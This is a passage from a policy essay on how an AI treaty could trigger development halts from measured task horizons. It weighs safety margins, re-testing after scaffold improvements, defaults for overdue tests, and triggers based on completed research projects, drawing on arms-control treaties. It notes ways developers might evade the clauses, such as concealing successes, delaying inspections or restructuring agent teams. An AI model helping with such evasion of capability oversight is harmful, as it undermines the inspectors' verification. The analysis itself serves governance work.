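The result of the team in the example would count if the team spent $30,000 but not if it spent $300,000, although a laboratory racing to build the next model might gladly pay the larger amount. Inspectors could reduce this gap by testing at several budgets. If the horizon was still rising at the largest budget, they would treat the measurement as a lower bound and apply a margin to it.

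### What a safety margin costs

A margin lets inspectors run only the cheap test. They measure the model in the reference scaffold and compare its horizon with the trigger divided by the margin, which stands in for whatever better scaffolds and teams could add. A larger margin brings the halt forward by

time lost = doubling time × log₂(margin)

With a trigger of 334 hours and horizons that double every four months, the choices are:

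| Margin | Cutoff in the reference scaffold | How much earlier the halt comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 239 hours | 2 months |
| 2 | 167 hours | 4 months |
| 4 | 83.5 hours | 8 months |
| 8 | 42 hours | 12 months |

In the example, if reference horizons had been growing at that pace, they would have passed 83.5 hours a little over two months before the model reached 125 hours. From the later date, the best-scaffold horizon would take less than two months to reach 334 hours, and the reference horizon nearly six. A reference-scaffold clause with the fourfold margin would therefore halt development about four months before a best-scaffold clause, and about eight months before the same clause without the margin.

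Because we don't know what better software can do, doctors, programmers and everyone else who uses AI would go without those eight months of improvements, and the halt might prove unnecessary. If competent scaffolds differed as little on two-month tasks as they did in the 2026 comparisons, a model that just reached the 83.5-hour cutoff would have a horizon of at most about 117 hours with the best scaffold. But the gap between scaffolds may be wider on tasks that long, and the margin also has to cover teams and measurement error. A twofold margin is enough for the scaffolds in the example but doesn't cover the team.

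Halting early also gives the other parties time to react if one of them cheats. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for similar warning by keeping the country at least a year away from having a bomb. If a party to an AI treaty cheated after a halt at the fourfold cutoff and kept up the old pace, it would need eight months to reach a two-month horizon in the reference scaffold, and less time in a better one. A full year by the same measure would require an eightfold margin. A secret project with fewer chips would probably be slower.

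Shorter tasks also make measurement easier. Timing two people on each of fifty 83.5-hour tasks takes about four years of skilled work, compared with nearly 17 years for two-month tasks. The cutoff would still be about five times METR's 16-hour ceiling of May 2026.

A fourfold margin would also leave the parties little time to negotiate. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more in May 2026. If horizons doubled every four months from there, the leading model would reach 83.5 hours within ten months, in early 2027.

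Drafters could make the first crossing trigger further tests instead of a halt. A model above 83.5 hours in the reference scaffold would then have to be tested in stronger scaffolds and in teams, and only a confirmed result above 334 hours would stop development. MIRI's draft has a similar band for computing, in which a developer must report a training run but may still carry it out. In the example, the model would enter the band at 125 hours, and inspectors would then find the 250-hour horizon and test the team. This avoids most of the early halt, but it relies on the inspectors finding the best configuration before anyone else does. The tests would also have to be quick, because if they took six weeks, the developer's next model could have a horizon about 30% longer by the time they finished.

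### Testing again when scaffolds improve

A model's attributed horizon goes out of date even if nobody retrains it. In the example, if a new scaffold raised success on 250-hour tasks from 50% to about 54%, the best-scaffold horizon would reach 334 hours, assuming the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's success curve. With a slope of 1, success would have to rise to 57%. Competent scaffolds often differ by about that much, so one ordinary software release could trigger a halt.

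The parties to START I updated their data every six months, and within five days of a change that affected it. An AI treaty could work the same way, with inspectors testing leading models twice a year and again whenever someone published a scaffold that raised scores on an agreed set of short tasks by, say, five points. Short tasks make this check quick, but a scaffold that helps mainly with memory could go unnoticed because its gains would appear only on long tasks.

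The clause also has to say what happens if a test is late. In MIRI's draft, a training run goes ahead if the inspectorate neither responds within 30 days nor gives notice that it needs longer. A similar rule for re-testing would let a developer keep an old, low result by delaying access. It would be safer to count a model as over the trigger if its test is overdue because its developer has not cooperated. SALT II used the same kind of default for the two Soviet missile areas, where it counted every launcher at the higher level.

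Inspectors would occasionally have to replace the reference scaffold as well. They could run several older models in both the old and new scaffolds and adjust the margin by the difference. If the new scaffold lengthened those models' horizons by 50%, the fourfold margin would shrink to about 2.7 and the cutoff would rise from 83.5 hours to 125. Without the adjustment, the new scaffold would bring the halt forward even if the models hadn't changed.

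### A second trigger for completed projects

A separate trigger could count finished projects. It would cover broad work, which METR's rule on splittable tasks excludes, and would still compare a team with one person working alone.

A single completed project is too little evidence to trigger a halt. On METR's curve, a system with a 125-hour horizon would complete a 334-hour project between 27% and 36% of the time, depending on the slope. At the lower rate, a developer that tried five such projects would have about an 80% chance of finishing at least one. A clause triggered by a single success would therefore halt systems far below the two-month line and encourage developers to conceal their successes.

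Requiring a success rate helps. Inspectors could give the system ten fresh projects and halt development if it completed at least five. A system with a 250-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would still complete five or more about 44% of the time. Requiring eight would cut that to 2%, but a system that could complete 80% of such projects would then avoid the halt about a third of the time. More projects would distinguish the two systems better. Timing two people on each of ten projects would take about 40 months of skilled labour, so drafters could require several dozen projects and still use less labour than a full collection of two-month tasks would take.

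The harder choice is which projects to use. They should be pieces of AI research, such as answering a question that researchers have answered but not yet published, because the two-month figure is based on the time it takes to write a machine-learning paper. If any software project counted, the Bun conversion would have met a two-month test many times over in May 2026, even though it was a translation job and doesn't show that the agents could take over AI research. Inspectors would have to keep the projects secret, replace them after use and ask experts to judge the results. Experts often disagree about the same paper, so a party that wanted to continue could dispute their judgment.

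Some ways of organizing agents won't fit any of these clauses. SALT II covered such gaps with a general promise by each country not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". A similar promise would cover a developer that turned its agent team into a single agent with a library of instructions just to escape a clause on teams. But it would give inspectors no number to check, and a country under suspicion would usually deny that it meant to evade the treaty.

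START I had a more definite rule for designs its drafters couldn't foresee. If a party built a missile with a fundamentally new front section, a joint commission had to agree how to count it. Until then, the missile counted as carrying the highest number of warheads its owner had tested it with. An AI treaty could apply the same interim rule to a new kind of agent team, counting the team by the longest project it had completed.
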